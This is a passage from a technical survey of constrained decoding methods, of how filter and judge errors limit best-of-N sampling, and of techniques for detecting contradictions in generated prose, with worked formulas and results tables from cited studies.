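### Checking fewer tokens

Token masking can be slow when the rule is an arbitrary program, because the program has to test every token in the vocabulary at each position, and a vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens. Lipkin and colleagues avoid this by applying rejection sampling to single tokens. They draw a token and test it, and if it breaks the rule, they remove it and draw again. Removing forbidden tokens doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others, so the accepted token has the same distribution as it would under token masking.

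Sequential Monte Carlo also needs the total probability of the permitted tokens as a weight, and the system no longer computes it. In adaptive weighted rejection sampling, Lipkin and colleagues estimate it by continuing to draw until a permitted token comes up a second time:

estimate = (1 − r) / (n + 1)

Here r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. Suppose a forbidden token has probability 0.3 and a permitted token has probability 0.7. With probability 0.49 the program never draws the forbidden token, and the estimate is 1. With probability 0.21 it draws the forbidden token only in the second round, and the estimate is 1/2. With probability 0.3 it draws the forbidden token in the first round, and the estimate is 0.7/2, or 0.35. The average is 0.49 + 0.105 + 0.105 = 0.7, the permitted token's probability.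 A single estimate can be far off, but sequential Monte Carlo converges to the target if the estimates are right on average.

When the model had to write strings that fit a pattern, full token masking took 6.9 seconds per string. The new method took 0.13 seconds with similar accuracy, and usually tested only two or three tokens per position. Lipkin and colleagues also compared four approaches on several tasks, using small Llama models. The table gives accuracy and seconds per request. The results in the "masking" column come from their faster method, which samples from the same distribution as token masking.

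| Task | No constraint | Masking | 10 whole drafts, failures discarded | Sequential Monte Carlo, 5 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries (Spider) | 53.0%, 0.8 s | 56.9%, 1.1 s | 60.0%, 2.8 s | 60.8%, 5.3 s |
| JSON documents | 68.3%, 2.4 s | 78.1%, 3.8 s | 84.5%, 6.2 s | 90.3%, 10.5 s |
| Goals in a planning language | 3.2%, 1.1 s | 18.0%, 0.8 s | 20.5%, 4.6 s | 52.8%, 2.6 s |
| Strings that fit a pattern | 57.0%, 0.1 s | 99.3%, 0.1 s | 78.1%, 0.3 s | 99.0%, 0.4 s |

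For SQL, discarding whole drafts was about as accurate as sequential Monte Carlo and took half the time. For planning goals, where the unconstrained model was right only 3% of the time, ten drafts were far too few. Masking fell short on JSON because the check on unfinished documents caught only some violations.

The ten-draft method failed on 22% of requests for patterns, although a single draft succeeded 57% of the time on average. If every pattern had that same 57% chance, all ten drafts would fail only about once in 5,000 requests. Some patterns must therefore be easy for the model and others nearly impossible, so an operator should measure the acceptance rate separately for each kind of request.

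### Revising whole drafts

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a valid draft and changes it repeatedly. In the version by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, token masking writes the first draft, x. The program then picks a point in the text, keeps everything before it, and has the model rewrite the rest with token masking. The new draft x′ replaces the old one with probability

min{1, p(x′) · q(x | x′) / (p(x) · q(x′ | x))}

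where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current draft is x. The formula needs only the ratio of the two drafts' probabilities, so the unknown Z cancels out. Every draft along the way is valid, and the program can stop at any time.

In the three-bit example, suppose the program always rewrites the whole string. Token masking proposes 100 with probability 1/2 and 010 with probability 1/4. The program always accepts a move from 100 to 010, but accepts a move from 010 to 100 only half the time. This exactly offsets the excess proposals of 100, so in the long run each valid string appears a third of the time.

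Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues compared the drafts' distribution with the model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Ten steps reduced the divergence by a factor of about 2 to 5 compared with token masking, averaged over their benchmark problems. Rewriting the whole text at each step worked best.

They also used the drafts for fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of varied inputs. For each method, they gave a fuzzer 100 starting files and ran it for an hour. In SQLite, the fuzzer reached 28.3% of the code's branches with files from token masking and 33.7% with files from the best variant of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Oddly, the variants that came closest to the target distribution reached fewer branches, though the differences were small. The experiment covered only one language model and two programs. It supports using Markov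 chain Monte Carlo to produce varied test files more strongly than it supports the idea that a closer match to the target distribution is always better.

Locally constrained resampling repairs an ordinary draft instead. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, describe it as follows:

1. The model writes a draft without any constraint.
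2. For each position, the program computes how probable every other token would be there if the rest of the draft stayed the same.
3. It treats the positions as independent. This is inaccurate, but it makes it possible to compute the distribution conditioned on the rule exactly, and to sample valid texts close to the draft.
4. It weights these texts by how probable they are under the real model, compared with the simplified one, and resamples.

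Ahmed and colleagues compared token masking and resampling as ways to enforce a list of forbidden words on Llama3-8B. The unconstrained model produced at least one toxic continuation for 38.3% of prompts that invited toxic language. Token masking reduced this to 32.4%, and resampling to 28.0%. If a mask blocks only the last word of an insult, the model can finish the insult another way, whereas resampling can also change the earlier words. Most of the toxicity remained because a word list is a local rule, and toxicity often depends on more than individual words.

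They also report a perfect score on Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, which two commercial models from 2024 solved less than half the time. The perfect score shows little about the language model, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution and any method that guarantees the rules are followed will find it.

### Prefix verifiers and backtracking

Any method that acts on unfinished text needs a way to judge it. A perfect prefix verifier is a program that determines whether the text so far can be completed into a valid one. Botta and colleagues prove that such a verifier can greatly reduce the number of calls to the model. Suppose a model writes D fair bits and the only valid string is all zeros. Rejection sampling needs 2^D drafts on average, each of which takes D calls. With a prefix verifier, the system can redraw each bit until it is 0, which takes an average of two calls per bit.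 For 20 bits, rejection sampling takes about 21 million calls on average, while using the verifier takes 40.

They also prove that no algorithm can always make up for the lack of a verifier. In their example, a valid string of D bits has an even number of 1s. The model draws all bits but the last at random, then adds a last bit that makes the number of 1s odd, except after one secret beginning, when it makes the number even. There are 2^(D−1) possible beginnings, and calling the model with a wrong one reveals nothing about the right one. In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average, although checking a finished string is easy.

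However, a perfect prefix verifier may be impossible to run. Suppose each bit indicates whether an item of known weight goes into a bag, and the total must be exactly 50 kilograms. Checking a finished selection only requires addition, but checking whether a partial selection can still reach 50 kilograms is a version of the knapsack problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case.

In practice, a trained classifier can replace the verifier. Botta and colleagues combine one with backtracking. When the classifier rejects the text so far, the system erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the most probable ones and continues sampling. It can backtrack only a limited number of times per text. Erasing several tokens helps because the mistake often occurs several tokens before it becomes visible.

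They first tried it on a small model trained to write strings of balanced brackets. On 10,000 unusual beginnings, plain sampling made about 462 errors. Allowing up to four backtracks of four tokens each reduced this to 200. They then had CodeLlama, a 2023 model for program code, write test cases for a simple function. The share of distinct, correct test cases rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. With a classifier that gave random scores, the share was 66.3%, so the gain came from the classifier's accuracy and not from the rewriting. Backtracking worked best when used only where the classifier's score strongly indicated an error, because the system had few attempts. A trained verifier also makes mistakes, which limit any method that relies on it.

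Redrawing tokens with a verifier distorts probabilities just as token masking does. Melcer and colleagues reduce the distortion by choosing how far to go back. After an error, their method subtracts the failed text's probability from the model's distribution, as ASAp does. It then goes through the draft from the beginning and keeps each token with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one, capped at 1. At the first token it rejects, it draws a replacement and continues from there. The subtraction barely changes most probabilities, so the method usually keeps most of the draft.

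Melcer and colleagues compared three methods on strings of three letters from A, B and C, with every string that begins with A forbidden except AAC. The KL divergence from the target was 0.38 for token masking, 0.15 for their method and 0.001 for ASAp. The methods needed 1.11, 1.21 and 1.23 model calls per output letter, respectively. ASAp is clearly the best choice for such short strings, but on the summary without the letter "a" it had produced only the words "History of Intelligence" after 2,000 calls, while their method produced a readable paragraph that obeyed the rule.

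### Valid form and faulty content

These methods can enforce only what the rule contains. In the xLAM experiment, every output from the hidden Markov method was valid, but more than a quarter were wrong. Ahmed and colleagues found the same gap when a small neural network had to find the easiest route across a game map. Their method produced only valid routes, but just 78% of them were the easiest.

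A formally valid text can still make no sense, like a hotel booking that ends before it begins. The operator could catch this error by adding a rule that compares the two dates. For free prose, someone writing such rules would have to foresee every way the facts could conflict, so catching contradictions generally requires reading for meaning.

### Choosing a method

The choice between discarding drafts and blocking tokens depends mainly on the share of drafts that pass and on whether the relative probabilities of valid texts matter. To estimate that share, an operator can draw about 300 drafts for each kind of request and run the check on them. If none passes, the share is probably below 1%, because at 1% all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time.

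The probabilities matter when many texts that satisfy the rule would still be wrong, as with function calls, or when the operator wants a varied and realistic set of texts. They matter less when satisfying the rule guarantees a useful result, as in Sudoku.

| Drafts that pass | Any valid text will do | Relative probabilities matter |
|---|---|---|
| More than about 10% | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling |
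| Fewer | Token masking that looks ahead to the length limit | Sequential Monte Carlo or Markov chain Monte Carlo |

The 10% threshold is a rule of thumb and corresponds to ten drafts on average per accepted text. It should be higher for long or urgent texts, and can be much lower for a job that runs overnight. Rejection sampling is the method to try first because it is exact, simple and works with any model, including commercial ones whose token probabilities the operator can't change. Stronger models also tend to break formal rules less often, so they need fewer drafts.

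When too few drafts pass, the choice of another method depends partly on the form of the rule. If a finite automaton can express the rule, globally constrained decoding works well as the proposal distribution for sequential Monte Carlo. If the rule exists only as a slow program that can check unfinished text, adaptive weighted rejection sampling avoids most of the checks. Markov chain Monte Carlo suits operators who already have a working token mask and can wait for several rewrites of each text.

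## How filter errors limit what repeated sampling can deliver

Rejection sampling and the methods that speed it up assume that the check makes no mistakes, but classifiers and judging models sometimes pass bad drafts. Drawing more drafts makes it more likely that one will pass, without making the accepted drafts any better.

### The success formula

Suppose a system draws up to N drafts for one request and releases the first that the filter accepts. Three numbers determine how often the user gets a good draft:

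- p is the share of the model's drafts that are good.
- τ is the share of good drafts that the filter accepts.
- f is the false acceptance rate, the share of bad drafts that the filter accepts.

A single draft is both good and accepted with probability a = τp. It is bad and accepted with probability f(1 − p), so the filter accepts a draft of either kind with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The system releases a good draft on the first try with probability a, on the second try with probability (1 − s)a, and so on. The sum over N tries is

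a · (1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a system that draws all N drafts and then picks one at random from those accepted. The results are equal because the order of the drafts is unrelated to their quality.

If each draft independently passes the filter with probability s, the chance that at least one of N drafts passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. The share of accepted drafts that are good is a/s, where a is the probability that a draft is both good and accepted. This share is the precision ceiling. It doesn't depend on N, so sampling more drafts can't raise the chance of returning a good one above a/s.

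Odds show what determines the ceiling. Among accepted drafts, the ratio of good to bad is

a / (f(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p) × τ/f

A filter that accepts sound drafts at rate τ and faulty ones at rate f multiplies the model's odds of a sound output by τ/f. This ratio limits the share of accepted drafts that are sound, however many are sampled, and halving both τ and f doesn't change that ceiling. A classifier that can't tell a sound pottery notice from a faulty one has a τ/f of 1, so its ceiling is p, the share of the model's drafts that are sound before filtering. A program that checks formal proofs has an f of zero, so its ceiling is 100%, and its false rejections only increase the number of drafts needed.

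### A local check and a whole-text check

As a made-up example, suppose 60% of a model's drafts are good. A local check accepts 95% of the good drafts and 90% of the bad ones. A whole-text check accepts 85% of the good drafts and 20% of the bad ones.

For the local check, a = 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and s = 0.57 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.93, so the ceiling is 0.57/0.93, or about 61%. For the whole-text check, a = 0.51 and s = 0.59, so the ceiling is about 86%. The table shows how often each system releases a good draft, a bad draft or nothing.

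| Drafts allowed | Local check: good | bad | nothing | Whole-text check: good | bad | nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% | 36.0% | 7.0% | 51.0% | 8.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 61.0% | 38.5% | 0.5% | 71.9% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 61.3% | 38.7% | under 0.1% | 85.4% | 13.4% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 61.3% | 38.7% | under 0.1% | 86.4% | 13.6% | under 0.1% |

The local check does barely better than no filter, which would release a good draft 60% of the time. With the whole-text check, the success rate almost reaches its ceiling by five drafts, and another five add only one percentage point. Halving that check's false acceptance rate to 10% would help much more, since five drafts would then give a good result 91% of the time.

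When the system can write only one draft, either filter lowers the chance of delivering a good one, because it rejects some good drafts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, Iyengar found that with one attempt per bug, a filter based on a language model lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

Generating more drafts also raises the chance of releasing a bad one. With the whole-text check, that chance rises from 8% with one draft to 13.6% with ten. The additional good drafts are probably worth that risk if a bad draft is only a confusing notice, but if it could hurt someone, the operator may prefer to send a refusal as soon as the first draft fails.

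### Programs that pass their tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed how this ceiling affects computer code. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with unit tests, which both have extended versions with many more tests. They used the original tests as the filter and counted a program as correct if it also passed the extended tests. In one false acceptance, a function that should return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

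Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often if they came from weaker models. For several of these models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single, unfiltered program from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time. Such a model can't match GPT-4o's accuracy by resampling, however many programs it writes.

They also asked when a system should stop trying if releasing a wrong program has a cost. If every task were equally hard, an accepted draft would have the same odds of being correct no matter how many had been rejected before it, so it would be best either to keep trying until a draft passed or never to start. But tasks differ in difficulty, and each rejection suggests that the task is hard.

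Their model of this effect uses figures based on Llama 3.1 8B. The language model succeeds in 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of all tasks, and in 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests accept all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. The first draft is correct and accepted 56% of the time, and wrong but accepted 11% of the time. After two rejections, there is a 97% chance that the task is hard, and the third draft is more likely to be wrong but accepted (21%) than correct (15%). If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two drafts.

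In their HumanEval experiment, Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one. The best limit on attempts was then five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. With a smaller penalty for wrong programs, the best limit was much higher for some models, so an operator has to decide how bad a false acceptance is before using a limit from this study.

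The formula can also give the wrong ceiling when tasks differ in difficulty. In the model above, the ceiling is 96% for easy tasks and 37% for hard ones, which averages 72% over all tasks. Putting the average success rate of 56% into the formula gives 84%, which is far too high. As with acceptance rates, an operator should apply the formula separately to each kind of request and then average the results.

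### Good drafts that the system fails to find

Coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one draft is good, is what a system could achieve with a perfect filter. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.4% with 10,000, but the best of three methods for choosing an answer improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. One of the three, majority voting, picks the most common final answer, so it misses a correct answer that appears in only a few drafts.

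Iyengar reused these answers and found that majority voting stalled near 43%. The problems also varied widely in difficulty. The model solved the average problem on 27% of attempts, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding a second model helped less than expected because it tended to fail on the same problems.

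Iyengar's study covers seven sets of tasks in mathematics, science and programming, all with published drafts. For each set, a program called SPLIT estimated the numbers in the success formula from a labelled sample of drafts for half of the tasks. It then chose how many drafts to draw for the other half, which models to use and how much to check. In every setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. This is good evidence that the formula helps in choosing between plans, but weaker evidence that it can make exact forecasts. The largest errors in predicted success were often several points, though similar errors affected all the plans.

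### Stronger models can fool a fixed filter more often

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes may be harder to catch. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the false acceptance rate rose almost in step with the share of correct programs. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs fail only in unusual cases, which the original tests often omit.

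This is compatible with the finding that weak models' accepted programs are wrong more often, because the two studies use different denominators. Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model writes correct programs 10% of the time and the strong one 85% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. With the false acceptance rates above, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

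For filters that give a score, the operator can correct much of this effect by adjusting the threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which are trained to score the quality of answers, to compare wrong answers from a small and a large Llama model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did. An operator who upgrades the language model should therefore measure the filter's errors again and reset the threshold. A fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to reset, so the operator needs better tests.

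### Choosing the highest score

A system can also release the highest-scoring draft instead of choosing at random among the accepted ones. The ceiling is then the share of good drafts among those with the very highest scores, which may be higher or lower than a/s.

Suppose a judging model gives its highest score to very detailed texts, and that these contradict themselves more often because they contain more facts that can conflict. Out of 100 drafts, the scores might look like this:

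| Score | Good drafts | Bad drafts | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Medium | 46 | 4 | 92% |
| Low | 10 | 30 | 25% |

If the filter accepts medium and high scores and the system chooses at random among the accepted drafts, it can release a good draft at most 50/60, or 83%, of the time. If the system always takes the highest score, with ties broken at random, it releases a good draft 60% of the time with one draft, 74% with three and 58% with ten. As the number of drafts grows further, the rate falls towards 40%, which is worse than using no filter.

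*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls this rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, and the 2025 paper proposes a way to find the best stopping point. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more specific condition. Let u be a draft's rank among the model's possible drafts, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the chance that a draft of that rank is good. With N drafts, the chance of releasing a good one is

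V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

The factor N · u^(N−1) puts more weight on the top ranks as N grows. With 64 drafts, nearly half of the released texts come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues show that V(N) can fall only if Q falls somewhere as the score rises, so a judge whose higher scores always mean better drafts can't cause a decline. A judge may have good average accuracy and still fail, because average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the top 1%.

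The tests used 32 answers per request and covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. There were few such declines, all in programming. But a test with 32 answers can't show what would happen with 1,000, because a fault in the very highest scores might not appear in so small a sample.

The better method depends on the task. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weaker filters. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judging models selected the answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when a single judge decided which answers to accept.

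### Asking several judges

A majority vote among many fairly accurate judging models would almost always be right if their mistakes were independent, but in practice most of them often accept the same wrong answer. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight judging models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the judges.

Extra judges lower the precision ceiling if they multiply the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than the acceptance rate for good drafts. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each fool 75% of judges, and the other 40% each fool 5%. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a very large panel that votes by majority accepts the 60% that fool most judges. Suppose also that 90% of correct answers convince every judge and the rest convince none, so a single judge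 and the panel both accept 90% of correct answers. If 40% of all answers are correct, the ceiling falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel.

A panel of judges can also help. If each correct answer convinces 60% of judges, a single judge accepts 60% of the correct answers and a large panel accepts all of them. With the same wrong answers as before, the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Both effects occur in real data. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine such verdicts, which could include the same judge more than once:

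| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | up 5% | down 25% |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | up 3% | up 7% |
| Tasks on which the ceiling fell | 61% | at most 14% |
| Change in correct answers released | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

The first two rows show relative changes. On MATH-500, the extra verdicts did almost no damage on average, but they took nine times as much compute as a single verdict and brought no benefit.

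Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested judges on a task closer to checking prose. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

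where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If φ is 0, the panel is worth k judges, and if φ is 1, it is worth one. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. With independent errors, the panel would have reached about 94%. On a second collection of sentence pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

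All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. In about half of these shared errors, the judges reported a contradiction where most people saw none. In a filter that rejects contradictions, such errors would be false rejections, which are usually less harmful than false acceptances. The panel's low accuracy is partly due to the choice of pairs, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed.

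*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports similar results for judges that choose the better of two answers. Ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. Someone building a filter should therefore compare a panel with its best single member before paying for the panel.

### When the model and the filter share a false premise

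The model and the filter can also make the same errors because they work from the same mistaken information. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding one misleading sentence to programming tasks, such as a false statement that a list is sorted. The correct program and the hidden tests that measured success stayed the same. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and a filter chose one using tests that a language model had written from the same misleading description.

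In one task, the filter selected a program that stopped checking a list at the first even number and treated all later numbers as even. The filter's tests contained no list that mixed odd and even numbers in a way that exposed the mistake. Another of the 64 programs checked every number and did better on the hidden tests, but the filter did not choose it.

The false sentence lowered the share of selected programs that were correct in all eleven combinations of model and task set, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. The largest drop was from 85.8% to 72.0%, for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval. In this case, the filter also missed a correct program among the 64 more often, on 12.0% of tasks with the false sentence compared with 4.7% without it.

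The filter was part of the cause. When the instructions for writing tests included the false sentence, the share of the filter's tests that contradicted the premise fell by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. When He, Wang and colleagues then removed the sentence from only those instructions and kept the 64 programs fixed, the filter missed fewer correct programs.

They also compared several remedies, using a smaller Qwen model. The table shows how often the selected program was correct:

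| Remedy | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 77.0% |
| More tests from the same filter | 78.0% |
| More programs, same filter | 76.7% |
| A separate check that does not rely on the premise | 81.8% |
| The same separate check with more computation | 82.4% |

A correct program was available for about 90% of the tasks, so even the best remedy recovered less than half of the missed tasks. The comparison still suggests that money is better spent on evidence from a different source than on more drafts or more tests based on the same assumption.

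### From code and mathematics to prose

The success formula applies to prose without change, because it uses only the shares of drafts that are good and accepted. But it requires the drafts for a request to be independent. Iyengar notes that the formula does not model duplicates or near-duplicates, which seem likely in prose. If ten drafts of the pottery notice all copy a wrong closing time from the request, drawing ten more won't help.

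The measured error rates are much harder to transfer to prose. A mathematics problem usually has one final answer, and a program can be run against hundreds of tests, but people have to judge whether a notice or a report is good. Stroebl and colleagues argue that repeated sampling has a ceiling whenever the filter accepts some wrong outputs, but they caution that tasks other than code might behave differently. Brown and colleagues leave creative writing as an open problem because comparing drafts of it is more subjective. Majority voting also has no simple equivalent for prose, since two good reports rarely have the same wording.

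The closest evidence on judging whether statements agree comes from results on Kohli's sentence pairs. These suggest that several models checking for contradictions would share many mistakes, but finding a conflict between two distant sentences in a long report is a different and probably harder task.

It also seems plausible that a stronger model writes fewer but subtler contradictions, just as its wrong programs are harder to detect, though these studies did not test this. The experiment with false premises suggests a similar risk for prose. If a customer wrongly states in a request that the village hall is open all day, a judging model that relies on the request may accept a notice for an afternoon workshop. Comparing the notice with the hall's timetable would catch the error, because the timetable does not depend on what the customer wrote.

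## Checking a finished text for contradictions

In Kohli's test, judging models compared two sentences placed side by side. A filter checking a finished draft must first find the sentences that conflict, which may be pages apart. It can give the whole text to one judging model, compare the sentences in pairs, extract the facts into a table and check the table for contradictions, or pick out suspicious passages and compare only those. These methods need different amounts of computation and miss different contradictions.

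### Letting one judge read the whole text

The operator sends the draft to a judging model with an instruction such as "Determine whether the document is self-contradictory", the wording in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026). The model answers yes or no and quotes the conflicting sentences, so that a program can confirm that they occur in the draft. This check takes one call per draft and can in principle catch conflicts among three or more statements.

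*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method on ContraDoc, a collection of 891 documents that includes news articles, encyclopedia articles and stories. The documents average about 38 sentences, and 449 of them contain one sentence that contradicts the rest. When GPT-4o judged each document several times, it flagged about 79% of the faulty documents and about 30% of the sound ones. If one document in ten were faulty, checking 100 documents would produce about 8 correct alarms and 27 false ones, and about 2 of the 65 unflagged documents would be faulty. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

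A judge often stops after finding one conflict. Tan and colleagues therefore delete the sentences it named and ask again until it finds no more conflicts. A last call rechecks all the named sentences and keeps only those that seem inconsistent. This gives whoever repairs the text a better list of faulty sentences, but it doesn't change which drafts pass, because the judge's first answer decides that.

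A model asked to list a text's contradictions is more likely to leave some out when the text is long. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, read whole machine-written stories. It reported 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000, so five times as much text produced only two and a half times as many reports. Wan and Chen attribute this to the judge's inability to list every contradiction in so long a text. In a separate test with planted errors, they found the judge was no worse at catching explicit contradictions when up to 100,000 words came before them. A filter that only accepts or rejects texts needs to find just one contradiction, so incomplete lists affect it less than they affect a study that counts errors.

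Their remedy is to insert a marker about 10,000 words before the end. The judge reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting statements comes after the marker, but it uses everything before the marker as evidence. An operator could cover a whole draft by moving the marker back 10,000 words at a time. A 100,000-word draft would need ten readings, ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 words, which together cover 5.5 times as much text as a single reading of the whole draft.

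### Comparing sentences in pairs

A much smaller model, called a classifier, can compare the sentences if it sees only two at a time. Researchers train these classifiers to predict whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The filter splits the draft into sentences, runs the classifier on the pairs and rejects the draft if any pair's contradiction score exceeds a threshold.

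A text of n sentences has n − 1 neighbouring pairs and n(n − 1)/2 pairs in all. For 100 sentences, that makes 99 and 4,950. Suppose the classifier raises a false alarm on one consistent pair in a thousand. Checking every pair in a 100-sentence text with no contradictions then produces about five false alarms (4,950 × 0.001). If the errors are independent, the chance that the text produces no false alarms is 0.999^4950, or 0.7%.

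| Sentences | Pairs in all | Expected false alarms | Sound texts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 124,750 | 125 | practically none |

Checking only neighbouring sentences would let 91% of the sound 100-sentence texts pass, but it would miss every contradiction between sentences that are further apart. For 95% to pass when all pairs are checked, the classifier could raise no more than one false alarm in about 97,000 pairs. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because one oddly worded sentence can seem to contradict many others, so somewhat more sound texts would pass than the table shows.

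*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tests the method on 414 short stories, half of which contain a planted contradiction. The classifier labels 91% of sentence pairs correctly on a standard test. It flagged all the flawed stories, but also more than nine in ten of the sound ones. In a story of 40 sentences, with each pair checked in both orders, a false alarm on one pair in 600 would be enough to cause this. The classifier located the planted contradiction in only 2% of the flawed stories, so in nearly all of them it flagged the wrong sentences.

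Many false alarms arise because a check compares sentences without their context. "The hall was empty" contradicts "The hall was full of people" unless a few hours pass between them, and a check that sees only those two sentences misses the one that mentions the hours. Context also helps in checking summaries. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge stopped flagging correct sentences once it could read the article they summarised.

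A pairwise filter therefore needs a second stage, in which a judging model rereads each flagged pair in context. If the judge dismisses 95% of the false alarms, a 100-sentence text with no contradictions has about 0.25 false alarms left on average and passes 78% of the time. The second stage adds about five model calls per text. The judge will also dismiss some real contradictions. If the classifier catches 80% of contradictions and the judge confirms 90% of those, the filter catches 72% overall. It still misses any contradiction that appears only when three statements are combined, because the first stage checks only pairs.

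### Testing a table of facts

A model can also go through the draft passage by passage and record each fact about a person, time or place in a table, which a program then tests. For the pottery notice, the table would include these rows:

| Subject | Property | Value | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | place | village hall | 1 |
| Workshop | start | 10 a.m. | 1 |
| Workshop | length | 4 hours | 3 |
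| Village hall | closing time | 1 p.m. | 5 |

The program adds four hours to the start time and finds that the workshop ends an hour after the hall closes. It can test any number of rows together, so it also catches conflicts among three or more statements if someone has written a rule that covers them.

Most missed contradictions come from errors in extracting the facts. A story may refer to the same woman as Ann, Mrs Lee and the doctor, and if the table lists her as three people, the check won't compare the facts recorded under each name. If the table merges two women called Ann, the check will report contradictions that aren't in the text. The table must also record when each fact holds, because a character can be in Leeds at breakfast and in London at dinner.

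A missing row can't conflict with anything, so an omission leads to a false acceptance. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) sets up a similar case with a record of clauses that later amendments have replaced. A simple lookup flags exactly the clauses that the record marks as replaced. When the experimenters delete a quarter or half of the record's links, the lookup can no longer flag the affected clauses.

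The tests take almost no compute, but extracting the facts can be expensive. DOME is a system that writes stories and keeps a graph of their characters and events. Wan and Chen found that it made about 3,500 model calls for a 10,000-word story and cost 76 cents, compared with 2 cents for writing the story in one go. A filter that extracts the facts of each passage once should need far fewer calls, because DOME also has to match and look up facts while it writes.

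### Picking out likely conflicts first

The fourth method reduces the number of comparisons by choosing the passages before pairing them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, use it in a program called ConStory-Checker. It runs on o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, and works in four steps:

1. The model scans the story for five categories of error, with separate instructions for each, and extracts passages that may conflict with others.
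2. It compares the extracted passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions, the type of error and the reason.
4. The program collects the results in a standard report.

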